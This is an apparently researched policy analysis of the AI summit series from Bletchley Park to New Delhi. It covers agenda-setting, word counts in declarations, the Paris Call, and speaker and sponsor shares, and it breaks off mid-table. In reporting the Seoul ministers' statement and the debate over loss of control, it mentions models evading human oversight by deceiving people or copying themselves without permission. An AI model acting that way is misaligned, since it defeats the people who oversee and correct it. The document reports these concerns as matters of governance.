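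The organisers presented the breadth as inclusion. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 people and organisations took part in the five working groups, and the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society groups. They wanted to "demystify" AI and move it "from science fiction to reality".

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, objected to the word "safety". Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes an interview in which she argued that it tends to focus on risks and so to hold people back. She also said before the summit that there was no evidence that an AI system could escape human control. The agenda did not mention that possibility, though Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, thought recent experiments had made it much harder to dismiss. Bouverot defended the omission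 in public, so it does not count as a non-decision.

There was also an economic argument. Before the summit, Bouverot had co-chaired a government-appointed commission on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that the commission largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype and suggested that others were using them to justify barriers to entry, which would protect the dominant firms, most of them American. Mistral, a French company, was trying to catch up with those firms, which gave the French government a motive to play down the risks. The leading firms may have a motive to play them up, but neither motive shows whether the risks are real.

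CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* treats the change of name as the clearest sign of a turn from safety to adoption. France had settled on "action" by 19 July, when Bouverot appeared on the Washington AI Network Podcast (2024) and the host introduced the event as the "AI Action Summit". That was months before Donald Trump's election victory and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, so neither caused the change, although both are popular explanations for it. They may have made other governments more receptive to the theme.

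Bouverot denied that France had changed the global conversation. She said the discussion had already moved on from the excitement that followed ChatGPT, and that the summit reflected this. Her denial deserves some weight because organisers usually like to claim influence. But it was also a convenient reply to critics who were accusing her of downgrading safety, because it attributed the change to a shift that was already under way.

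### New Delhi

India organised its summit around three "sutras" (Sanskrit for threads or guiding principles): People, Planet and Progress. Under these were seven "chakras", or wheels, each with its own working group: human capital; inclusion for social empowerment; safe and trusted AI; resilience, innovation and efficiency; science; democratising AI resources; and economic development and social good.

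Safety thus had its own place among the seven chakras, arguably a clearer one than in Paris. But most of the other chakras concerned who would get skills, computing power and economic growth from AI, and the summit's title, "Impact", directed attention to results that people could already see. The phrase "safe and trusted" also suggests a concern with whether users can rely on AI systems more than with whether those systems might escape control.

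The label "Safe & Trusted AI" came from Indian domestic policy. In March 2024 the cabinet approved a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, and gave that name to one of its seven parts. Others covered computing capacity, skills and start-up finance. The phrase was in use almost two years before the summit, which is good evidence that India brought its own priorities to the agenda. The guests may not have needed persuading, since many governments in the Global South had wanted cheaper access to computing for some time.

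The guests also brought their own agendas. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes American plans for a "Tech Corps" to give technical assistance abroad and a scheme to connect foreign companies with American AI technology. China's delegation promoted international governance and the benefits of open-source models. India's chakras were broad enough to cover both programmes, so the host had less control over what delegations discussed than the list suggests.

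### AI for Good

The ITU began in 1865 to link telegraph networks across borders. Today it coordinates radio frequencies, sets technical standards and helps poorer countries get connected. Unlike a national government, it has no power to license AI models or inspect laboratories. When it started AI for Good, it asked how AI could help to reach the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030.

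Starting from a useful application affects which risks come up. Someone who wants a chest X-ray tool to work in a rural clinic will soon ask whether its training data included patients like those at the clinic, whether the connection is reliable, and whether nurses trust the results. Bias and poor infrastructure are then obstacles to helping patients, and the remedies are better data, technical standards and training, all of which suit the ITU. The risk that a model could help someone make a pathogen does not come up this way, because removing it would not improve any application on display.

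This is only a tendency, and the organisers can resist it. They included safe and ethical development among their aims from the first summit, and Bengio and other researchers spoke about AI's blind spots at the July 2026 summit. Critics overstate their case when they treat the name "AI for Good" as proof that the ITU ignores danger. But unlike the government summits, AI for Good has kept the same host and starting point since 2017, so the same subjects will probably fit badly each year.

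### Proposals for a shared agenda

The most detailed criticism of the host-led model is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Written just before the Paris summit, it found that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. A host that sets its own agenda has a strong incentive to make the event succeed and can get its head of government involved. But the next host may drop a subject before work on it is finished, and may know less about it. In Seoul, for instance, companies promised to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit. Companies have much less reason to meet such a deadline if the new host has little interest in asking for the plans.

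The memo compares four ways of setting the agenda.

| Model | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-led (the present system) | Each host | Clear responsibility | Topics shift from summit to summit |
| Multiple workstreams | Groups of governments, companies and others, in parallel | Room for more voices and specialists | Groups may work in isolation |
| Coordinated succession | Three successive hosts together | Continuity over several summits | The largest of the three may dominate |
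| Steering committee | An international group | A long-term plan | Members may disagree, or have only token influence |

Velasco and colleagues prefer coordinated succession, with a steering committee to keep a multi-year plan up to date. They borrowed the idea from the European Union, where three successive presidencies draw up a joint 18-month programme. The comparison is imperfect because an EU presidency lasts only six months, while three yearly AI summits would span two years. That is a long time to keep to a plan in this field, so much would depend on how freely the committee could revise it.

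The memo also proposes splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, which here means roughly frontier AI plus specialised systems. A core group of countries would set its agenda, and the leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest, and the host would set the agenda. The memo recommends concentrating political declarations on Track 1.

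Several of the 30 authors had a stake in the memo's conclusions. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on AI, including the Bletchley Park summit, and was a lead negotiator for the Seoul summit, so the memo's praise for the first two summits is partly praise for his own work. Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart worked for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a seat in Track 1. People who had organised earlier summits also attended a workshop for the memo. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* advertises the initiative's part in "shaping global dialogue" at the summits. The authors disclosed their affiliations and noted that not all of them agreed with every recommendation. Their inside knowledge makes their account of how summits work more credible, but it isn't a good reason to defer to them on who should attend.

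The first objection to a narrow series is that it would exclude many countries. The memo's provisional list for Track 1 has 15 countries and the European Union, and none of the countries is in Africa or Latin America. It omits 13 countries that the UK invited to Bletchley Park, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Governments worried mainly about unaffordable computing, or software that does not work in their citizens' languages, would have those concerns discussed in Track 2, while the declarations and probably the most powerful leaders would be in Track 1. The memo anticipates the charge that "a small club of rich countries" would be deciding for everyone else. It also concedes that a focus on advanced AI could create artificial divisions. Biased answers from a frontier model, for example, would belong in both tracks.

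Their defence is that large meetings struggle to agree on anything specific. Velasco, the memo's first author, also argued in her article on the series that senior representatives cannot follow several workstreams in depth, so some would get only shallow attention. This is a fair objection to the format in Paris, where sessions ran at the same time, so a minister might not hear about a topic even if it was on the programme.

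But a broad membership can still address a narrow subject. Kenya has no frontier laboratory, yet an engineered pandemic or an AI-assisted attack on banks would harm it as surely as it would harm the Netherlands, which is on the list. The Bletchley Park summit had 28 invited delegations from every inhabited region and still produced an agreed text on advanced AI. The memo's argument for continuity is stronger than its argument for choosing members by technical capability.

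The argument that no other forum specialises in advanced AI has also weakened a little. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the G7 brought executives of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table at Évian, France, weeks before the first UN Global Dialogue. Governments that want a small discussion of powerful models can now have one elsewhere, although China is not a member of the G7.

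*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 update to the memo, found that the series still relied on host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat. By then, governments had announced hosts through 2028, which would make it easier for successive hosts to plan together if they wished.

### Geneva 2027

Switzerland, the next host, could not have applied under the rules in the 2025 memo, because only Track 1 countries could bid and it was not on the provisional list.

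The Swiss government set out its plans in August 2026. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using it reliably and responsibly. This resembles the memo's division between benefits and governance, but it puts benefits first and has no separate membership for each half. Neither priority singles out frontier AI. Switzerland also intends to use the summit to bring its scientific, economic and diplomatic strengths into the discussion, much as earlier hosts did.

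The government expects to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs on organising the event. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the European particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. She oversees all the preparations and will help to define the summit's themes, so the agenda is still partly open. The ministry for environment, transport, energy and communications is leading the work, together with the foreign and economic ministries.

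Switzerland has also barred sponsors from influencing the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. The rule does not cover side events or exhibitions, where sponsors could still choose what delegates see.

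## What the declarations said, from Bletchley to New Delhi

A host can choose a summit's themes alone, but it needs other governments to agree to the final declaration or statement. These documents changed a great deal in just over two years. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. In February 2026, 26 of those countries and 64 others endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

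### A word count

The four summits produced five main texts. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which leaders agreed in Seoul. The next day, ministers in Seoul agreed a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris summit produced the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration.

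Counting words is a crude way to compare these texts, but anyone can repeat it. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", and leave out titles and lists of signatories. To allow for differences in length, the table shows uses per 1,000 words, with the plain counts in brackets. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, uses "risk" 18 times in 1,135 words, or about 15.9 times per 1,000.

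| Text | Words | risk | safety | security | innovation | inclusive | voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 15.9 (18) | 10.6 (12) | 0.9 (1) | 1.8 (2) | 5.3 (6) | 0 |
| Seoul, leaders | 682 | 5.9 (4) | 11.7 (8) | 0 | 4.4 (3) | 2.9 (2) | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers | 1,777 | 12.4 (22) | 11.8 (21) | 3.4 (6) | 4.5 (8) | 1.7 (3) | 0 |
| Paris | 793 | 1.3 (1) | 5.0 (4) | 0 | 3.8 (3) | 5.0 (4) | 1.3 (1) |
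| New Delhi | 916 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 (2) | 4.4 (4) | 0 | 10.9 (10) |

Word totals vary slightly with the counting method. The columnist Parmy Olson gives 799 words for the Paris text in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, but using that total would not noticeably change any of the text's rates.

The fall in "risk" and "safety" and the rise in "voluntary" are too large to be accidents of phrasing. The other columns are less reliable. "Innovation" goes from two mentions at Bletchley to four at New Delhi, so a single sentence could explain why it seems to more than double.

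The results also depend on the counting rules. Counting "inclusivity" together with "inclusive" would raise the Seoul leaders' text from 2.9 to 7.3, the highest figure in that column. Some matches are also irrelevant, such as the only "security" in the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to food security.

The Paris text has "inclusive" in its title but uses the word no more often than the Bletchley Declaration. CSIS described the Paris summit as a move away from an "exclusive focus on safety". That phrase fairly describes the Bletchley Park agenda but not the declaration, which opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and has a passage on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

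### From "catastrophic" to "voluntary"

The Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm is about frontier AI. The signatories saw two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave developers of frontier models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged companies to be open about their plans and left each country free to classify risks in its own way.

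The Seoul ministers were more specific about AI risks than their predecessors, although neither Seoul text uses the word "catastrophic" and a count of that word alone would suggest that governments were losing interest. The ministers used "severe" eight times, mostly to describe risks from frontier AI. Their examples were models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a risk would be severe unless someone took steps to reduce it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

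The Paris Statement does not mention thresholds. Its only paragraph on trust and safety is three sentences long. In it, the signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They also promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Damage to public information is the only danger that the text explicitly calls a risk. At technology companies, "trust and safety" usually means the department that handles fraud and abusive content, and the paragraph seems to refer more to that kind of work than to loss of control.

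In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the summit, called the French text "vague" and "fluffy" and said it lacked firm commitments or concrete actions. He was right about safety but somewhat unfair about the rest, because nine countries, including Kenya, Germany and India, used the statement to launch a platform for AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use.

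The corresponding part of the New Delhi declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories agreed that understanding "the potential security aspects" remained important, but they named no threat. They then recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. In Entman's terms, the problem was no longer that nobody fully understood what powerful models could do, as it had been at Bletchley Park, but that people might not trust AI enough to benefit from it. The companies building the models, previously part of the problem, were now part of the remedy.

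The governments in New Delhi "take note" of an initiative in six places, a diplomatic formula for acknowledging something without committing to it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, although it never uses the word "voluntary". The ten uses of that word in the New Delhi declaration therefore show how anxious somebody was to rule out any obligation, rather than a loss of legal force.

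### Present harms that also disappeared

The later declarations contain less about discrimination, surveillance and disinformation than the earlier ones, so governments did not simply shift their attention from catastrophic risk to present harms.

| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul (both texts) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by attackers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
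| Bias | Yes | No | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disinformation or deceptive content | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environmental cost | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on work | In passing | Retraining | Yes | Retraining |
| Market concentration | No | No | Yes | No |

The Bletchley Declaration covers more of these subjects than its reputation suggests. Before the passage on frontier AI, the signatories listed fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, among others, and called all of them "critically important". The mention matters because 28 governments endorsed it, but it matters less than it might seem because they mostly left these issues to other forums, as the UK had planned.

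The Paris declaration comes closest to exchanging some harms for others. It added market concentration and discussed jobs and energy at some length, but left out bias and privacy. The New Delhi declaration kept only two present harms, both described mildly: AI's "growing demands" on energy and natural resources, and the need to retrain workers. It did not address faulty algorithmic decisions, such as a wrongly refused loan.

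This is a problem for the argument that alarm about catastrophic risk crowded out attention to present harms. That argument follows Schattschneider's idea of one conflict displacing another, and it implies that attention to present harms should have recovered once the alarm had gone. It didn't recover in these texts, and Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that discussion of present harms was also muted at the Paris summit itself. Competition for investment and growth may have displaced both subjects.

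### The draft and the refusals in Paris

The Paris text was already thin on safety before the summit. Officials in Brussels sent a version to EU governments on 7 February 2025, three days before the opening. That version, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a paragraph on trust and safety identical to the one in the final text. The organisers later made small changes, filling in the names of the countries behind the public-interest platform and replacing a sentence about mapping existing AI governance with one taking note of discussions elsewhere.

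A leaked copy of the statement was widely discussed on the first morning, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh. Later that day, The Times reported that the US had made it a condition that the statement not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

The final text meets only one of these conditions. It doesn't mention existential risk, but it names the UN General Assembly twice and has a passage on AI and the environment. If the report was accurate, France rejected the two conditions that conflicted with its own plans and had no objection to the third, since Macron's envoy had already played down loss of control. France therefore seems to have chosen to omit catastrophic risk. American pressure could have affected an earlier draft, since Donald Trump had been in office for 18 days by 7 February,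 but the note with that day's version mentions only a minor change to the title.

On the second day JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety". RUSI reported that he attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation and presented the US as the partner of choice. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* also quotes him on AI's uses in health care, national security and job creation. The speech made American policy clear, but it came four days after the draft statement, which France did not rewrite in response. Any effect it had must have been on later texts or on governments still deciding whether to sign.

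Neither the US nor the UK signed. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The word "security" does not appear in the text, which supports the second complaint. The UK said it agreed with much of the statement, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day.

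The US had given no formal reason when HCAMag published its report. According to RUSI, observers widely suspected that the US objected partly to the language on diversity and inclusivity, because it ran counter to the new administration's priorities. The UK, by contrast, objected to what the text left out.

The British explanation became less convincing a year later, when the UK endorsed a text in New Delhi with even less on global governance and only a vague reference to security. The UK may have been reluctant to sign in Paris without the US, and found it easier to sign in New Delhi, where the US signed too. This is a guess from the pattern of signatures, and no British official has confirmed it.

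The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed. The published list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice. The list omits the US, the UK and four other countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign, but any of these four could also be missing because its government sent nobody with the authority to sign.

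### Changed headings in New Delhi

India had named one of the summit's seven themes "Safe and Trusted AI", but the heading in the New Delhi declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The heading for another theme, "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", became "Access for Social Empowerment". The words "safe", "safety", "inclusive" and "inclusion" do not appear anywhere in the declaration.

The US signed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention safety, inclusivity or the UN. It had refused to sign the Paris declaration, and observers blamed that text's references to inclusivity. Vance had declined to discuss safety in Paris, and the US had reportedly wanted the UN left out of the text.

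Two changes that both match known American objections are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the texts do not show who asked for them. Washington may have dictated them, or India may have removed the words before anyone objected because it wanted both the US and China on the list, which would be a case of the anticipated reactions that Bachrach and Baratz warned about. The UK had also asked for more on security a year earlier. And the drafters changed a third heading, from "economic development" to "economic growth", for which there is no obvious diplomatic reason.

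The changes predate the summit. They appear in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated on 10 February, six days before the opening. The final version differs from that draft in little more than corrected spelling and the list of signatories.

### Whether longer lists make blander texts

A simpler explanation for the change in wording is that more governments had to agree to it. Each one can object to something, so a text that 90 countries accept will tend to contain less than one that 28 accept. The three best-known declarations fit this explanation well. As the number of countries rose from 28 to 57 to 90, "risk" fell from 15.9 uses per 1,000 words to 1.3 and then to none.

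The Seoul summit does not fit this pattern. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' declaration, which uses "risk" 5.9 times per 1,000 words and gives no example of a severe one. A day later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to the ministers' statement, which uses the word 12.4 times per 1,000 and contains the passages on weapons and evading oversight. (The Philippine News Agency counted only 19 countries at the summit.) The comparison is imperfect because leaders usually prefer a short, general text and leave the details to ministers, but it does show that 27 governments could agree on specific risks.

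Much larger groups have agreed on the word "safe". The UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in its title, and the Seoul leaders welcomed it in their declaration. The same governments have also signed very different texts. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the New Delhi list, and those 26 had all accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023.

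The position of one or two powerful governments seems to matter more than the number of signatories. The US signed the Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts under President Biden, and the wording on safety disappeared from the New Delhi text after Vice President JD Vance had stated his views on the subject. Paris is the exception, because the US did not sign and the text was still bland on safety, which the French government's own preferences are enough to explain.

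The longer list of signatories may explain why human rights dropped out of the text better than it explains why risk did. Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and none of them had signed at the earlier summits. But China and Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to human rights at Bletchley Park, so a text can mention human rights without losing every government that dislikes outside criticism.

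### What the texts leave out

Diplomatic texts record what governments could agree on, which is often much less than they discussed. The Seoul ministers had misinformation and bias on their programme, but neither word is in their statement. They may have discussed both topics without agreeing on wording, or run out of time, and the statement doesn't show which.

A declaration is also a poor record of whether a summit changed anyone's mind. The Paris and New Delhi texts were almost complete days in advance. At Bletchley Park, countries agreed to the declaration on 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summits may well have influenced these texts by giving officials a deadline, but the speeches and discussions could hardly have done so.

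A chair's summary can cover more of the discussion, but it also gives the host more freedom to emphasise what it wanted to hear.

A note to the Paris Statement explains that the statement concerns only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Perhaps nobody at Bletchley Park actually decided to exclude military AI, but by 2025 the exclusion was therefore an established rule that at least the drafters knew about.

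### The Paris Call

France returned to frontier AI outside the summit series on 9 November 2026, when Macron hosted around 50 people in Paris and by video. The Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first signatories included six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society signatories, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation.

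The version of the Paris Call in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) uses "risk" 13 times in about 877 words, or 14.8 times per 1,000. That rate is close to Bletchley's and more than ten times that of the statement France had drafted 21 months earlier. The signatories named cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They did not mention bias, privacy, disinformation, human rights, jobs or energy. This makes the Paris Call narrower than the Bletchley Declaration, which included a paragraph on present harms.

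The signatories made three main commitments. They agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accepted responsibility according to their role, which for developers includes being able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents, and governments would offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

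These promises are more detailed than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but they have no deadlines. Developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also noted that the text sets no shared risk limits, and reported the complaint of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that it lacked teeth. The Paris Call is weaker on limits than the Seoul ministers' statement, whose signatories at least planned to identify thresholds.

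The Paris Call does not confirm that small groups write stronger texts, because its signatories chose themselves. A government that disliked the subject could stay off the list, whereas at a summit its absence would embarrass the host. Later signatories also cannot weaken a finished text. By 10 November, the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and no longer included one company, Sakana AI. The wording had barely changed, although a list of urgent needs includes "verification" in the French and Dutch copies but not in the Canadian one.

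The host was the same as in February 2025, so something else must have changed its priorities. In June, Macron had already urged the G7 countries to work together on regulating advanced AI, at a meeting where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to draw up guardrails, according to WGAU (2026). The UN Security Council discussed AI in September. The Paris Call cited both meetings and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul as groundwork, but not the Paris Statement or the New Delhi declaration.

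The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The UK had refused to sign in Paris in 2025, then signed alongside the US in New Delhi, and this time signed without the US.

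## Who spoke and who paid: counts of speakers, sessions and sponsors

Governments signed the declarations, but most speakers at the larger summits were not ministers. Schattschneider argued that a newcomer can change a conflict just by joining it, so who attends a summit may matter as much as what its declaration says. Critics of AI for Good and of the New Delhi summit counted speakers and sessions to show that companies had too large a role in both. Their counts are mostly accurate, but they are much weaker evidence that companies influenced which risks participants discussed.

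### Speakers at AI for Good

Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab, gave a keynote at the 2025 summit. Afterwards, Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, classified the 82 speakers on the Centre Stage, the main platform, using affiliations from the event website. She counted 37 from industry (45.1%), five from academia (6.1%) and three from civil society (3.7%). The other 37 presumably came mostly from the UN, governments, the media and the arts. She concluded that the technology industry was largely deciding what "good" meant.

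Birhane was not a neutral observer. Her keynote criticised the idea of AI for social good, and the organisers had pressed her to change her slides two hours before she gave it. But she took her count from a public website, so anyone could repeat it.

Some speakers are hard to classify. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025 Speakers* includes Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, a messaging service that belongs to a non-profit foundation. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, worked at the time for the company Hugging Face. Yann LeCun had posts at both Meta and New York University. If Birhane counted all three as industry, reclassifying them would lower industry's share only from 45% to 41%, but moving them to civil society would double that group's total from three to six. The industry figure is therefore fairly reliable. The civil society figure is less so, although it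 is small under either classification.

A speaker's employer is also a poor guide to which risks they will raise. Whittaker, who runs a technology organisation, talked about the hidden costs of AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, is best known in these debates for warning about loss of control.

Counting speakers gives a keynote the same weight as a seat on a panel. According to ITU's programme, Birhane had 20 minutes on the Centre Stage on the first morning and Whittaker's session had 30, out of two and three-quarter hours. The two critics were 2% of the speakers, but their slots took up almost a third of that morning. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, got 20 minutes after lunch. One morning is a small sample, and counting minutes over the whole summit might give industry a larger or smaller share than Birhane's count does.

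Her count also covers less than a fifth of the speakers, since ITU advertised more than 450 for the whole summit. The Centre Stage was a sensible choice because it had the famous speakers and the online audience, but it can't represent the workshops, where much of the discussion of rights took place.

It is hard to say what share of speakers would normally come from industry, because AI for Good set out to find practical uses for AI, and the people who develop them mostly work for companies. One possible comparison is with the audience. ITU's breakdown of participants at the 2024 summit lists 18% from industry, 10% from start-ups and small firms, 14% from academia and 9% from non-profits. If the 82 speakers had matched that audience, about 23 would have come from companies, 11 or 12 from academia and seven from non-profits.

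By this measure, industry had 14 more speakers than its share, while academia and civil society each had fewer than half of theirs. The comparison mixes two years and two sets of categories, and organisers don't pick speakers to mirror the audience. Still, it suggests that the shortage of academics and campaigners is harder to justify than the number of executives.

### Sessions in New Delhi

Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, counted the organisers of the summit's 793 public events. In *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), he reports that government bodies helped organise about 40% of them (roughly 320) and that multinational companies and industry associations ran another 35% (roughly 280), which leaves about 200 for everyone else.

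Gupta published these figures the day before the summit opened, so they describe the planned programme rather than the sessions that took place. He did not publish a list showing how he classified each event. His government category seems to include "aligned technical and academic institutions", so a number of university sessions could be counted as government ones. It is also unclear which organiser should count when an event has several.

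He also searched for keywords and found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" filled the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. He called this a rough analysis, which is fair, because he checked the whole agenda for the first set of words but only the plenary titles, which were far fewer, for the second. Titles are also only a few words long, and speakers in a session on "trusted AI in welfare" might spend an hour on discrimination.

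Part of the mix reflects who applied. IndiaAI, the government programme behind the summit, issued an open call for outside bodies to host sessions, and its stated aims included promoting "underrepresented voices". If most applications came from companies, a 35% company share could mean that the organisers held them back, but the same share would look much worse if the organisers turned down many applications from rights groups. Without the list of rejected applications, Gupta's shares cannot show whether the government was selecting against anyone.

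His strongest point, which doesn't depend on percentages, is that chief executives had their own roundtable, while union leaders and human rights defenders had no equivalent meeting with heads of state. The government chose that format itself, regardless of who had applied to run a panel.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, by Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), describes the same pattern from a participant's perspective. They organised an official side event for more than 400 people and credited India with making room for civil society sessions in the main programme. But they reported that civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when the heads of state and senior executives were there. They call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but do not let them help set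 the agenda. Judged only by the number of sessions, civil society participation would look like a success.

Other figures are too vague to use. In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam contrasts about 150 academics in New Delhi with "many hundreds from industry", but gives no source or method. The 150 is very unlikely to be the number of academics who came, since registration was free and the event had several hundred thousand entries, though it might be the number who were invited. The Indian government's own tally, in New India Samachar's *Highlights from the AI Expo and Summit* (2026), lists 60 ministers and 500 "global AI leaders", a term that could include almost anyone.

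### Bletchley Park and Paris

The UK government's list of organisations attending the Bletchley Park summit has 120 entries: 46 from academia and civil society (38%), 40 companies and related bodies (33%), 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations.

Here too, some entries fit their categories poorly. The 40 company entries include EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Omidyar Group, mainly known for philanthropy. The academia and civil society entries include Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that has its own entry, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which the government of Abu Dhabi funds. Reclassifying such entries would change the shares by only a few percentage points.

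By a rough sorting, 24 of the 46 organisations are universities, national academies and similar research institutes. The other 22 are think tanks, foundations, campaign groups and a few odd cases. None of the 46 is a trade union, though AI's effect on jobs was on the agenda for one session. Several of the campaign groups work mainly on catastrophic risk. A summit could therefore include many "civil society" groups and still focus on a narrow choice of risks, as critics said this one did.

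No comparable list appears to be public for Paris. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* counts companies and civil society organisations together in its total of 800 bodies consulted, so the number of companies cannot be determined from it. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* describes a first-day forum at the Grand Palais with businesses, researchers, artists and campaigners, and a second-day meeting of heads of state. Companies and investors also had a "Business Day" at Station F, a centre for start-ups. Hickok and colleagues say that access to the main summit was restricted.

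| Event | Unit counted | Industry | Academia and civil society | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 120 organisations attending | 33% | 38% | 28% governments and multilateral bodies |
| AI for Good, 2025 | 82 Centre Stage speakers | 45% | 10% | 45%, mostly UN, governments, media and arts |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 793 public events, by organiser | About 35% | Part of the remaining 25%, with some under government | About 40% government |

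These units are too different to rank. Birhane's count covers only speakers, whereas an organisation on the Bletchley Park list may not have spoken at all during the two days.

Even so, the table suggests that the number of companies at a summit does not decide which risks it takes up. Industry had about a third of the places at Bletchley Park and about a third of the events in New Delhi. Yet the Bletchley Park summit produced a warning of catastrophic harm, while the New Delhi summit produced a declaration without the word "risk". Which companies came, and what the host asked them to talk about, must have mattered more than how many there were.

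### What sponsors could buy

AI for Good is the best-documented case because ITU has published its prices. In 2023, ITU sold year-round online packages for 5,000 to 200,000 Swiss francs. It told buyers of the more expensive ones that they could hold live sessions on a "topic of your choice" and "align" their brand with the UN. According to its 2024 brochure, ITU offered sponsors of that year's summit a "mainstage speaking opportunity" and invitations to lunches with ambassadors and UN leaders for 250,000 francs, or a speaking slot on a smaller stage for 100,000.

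The ITU brochure for 2025 kept the top price, raised the Gold package by half and offered a longer menu.

| Package, 2025 | Price in Swiss francs | Stage time | Access to people |
|---|---|---|---|
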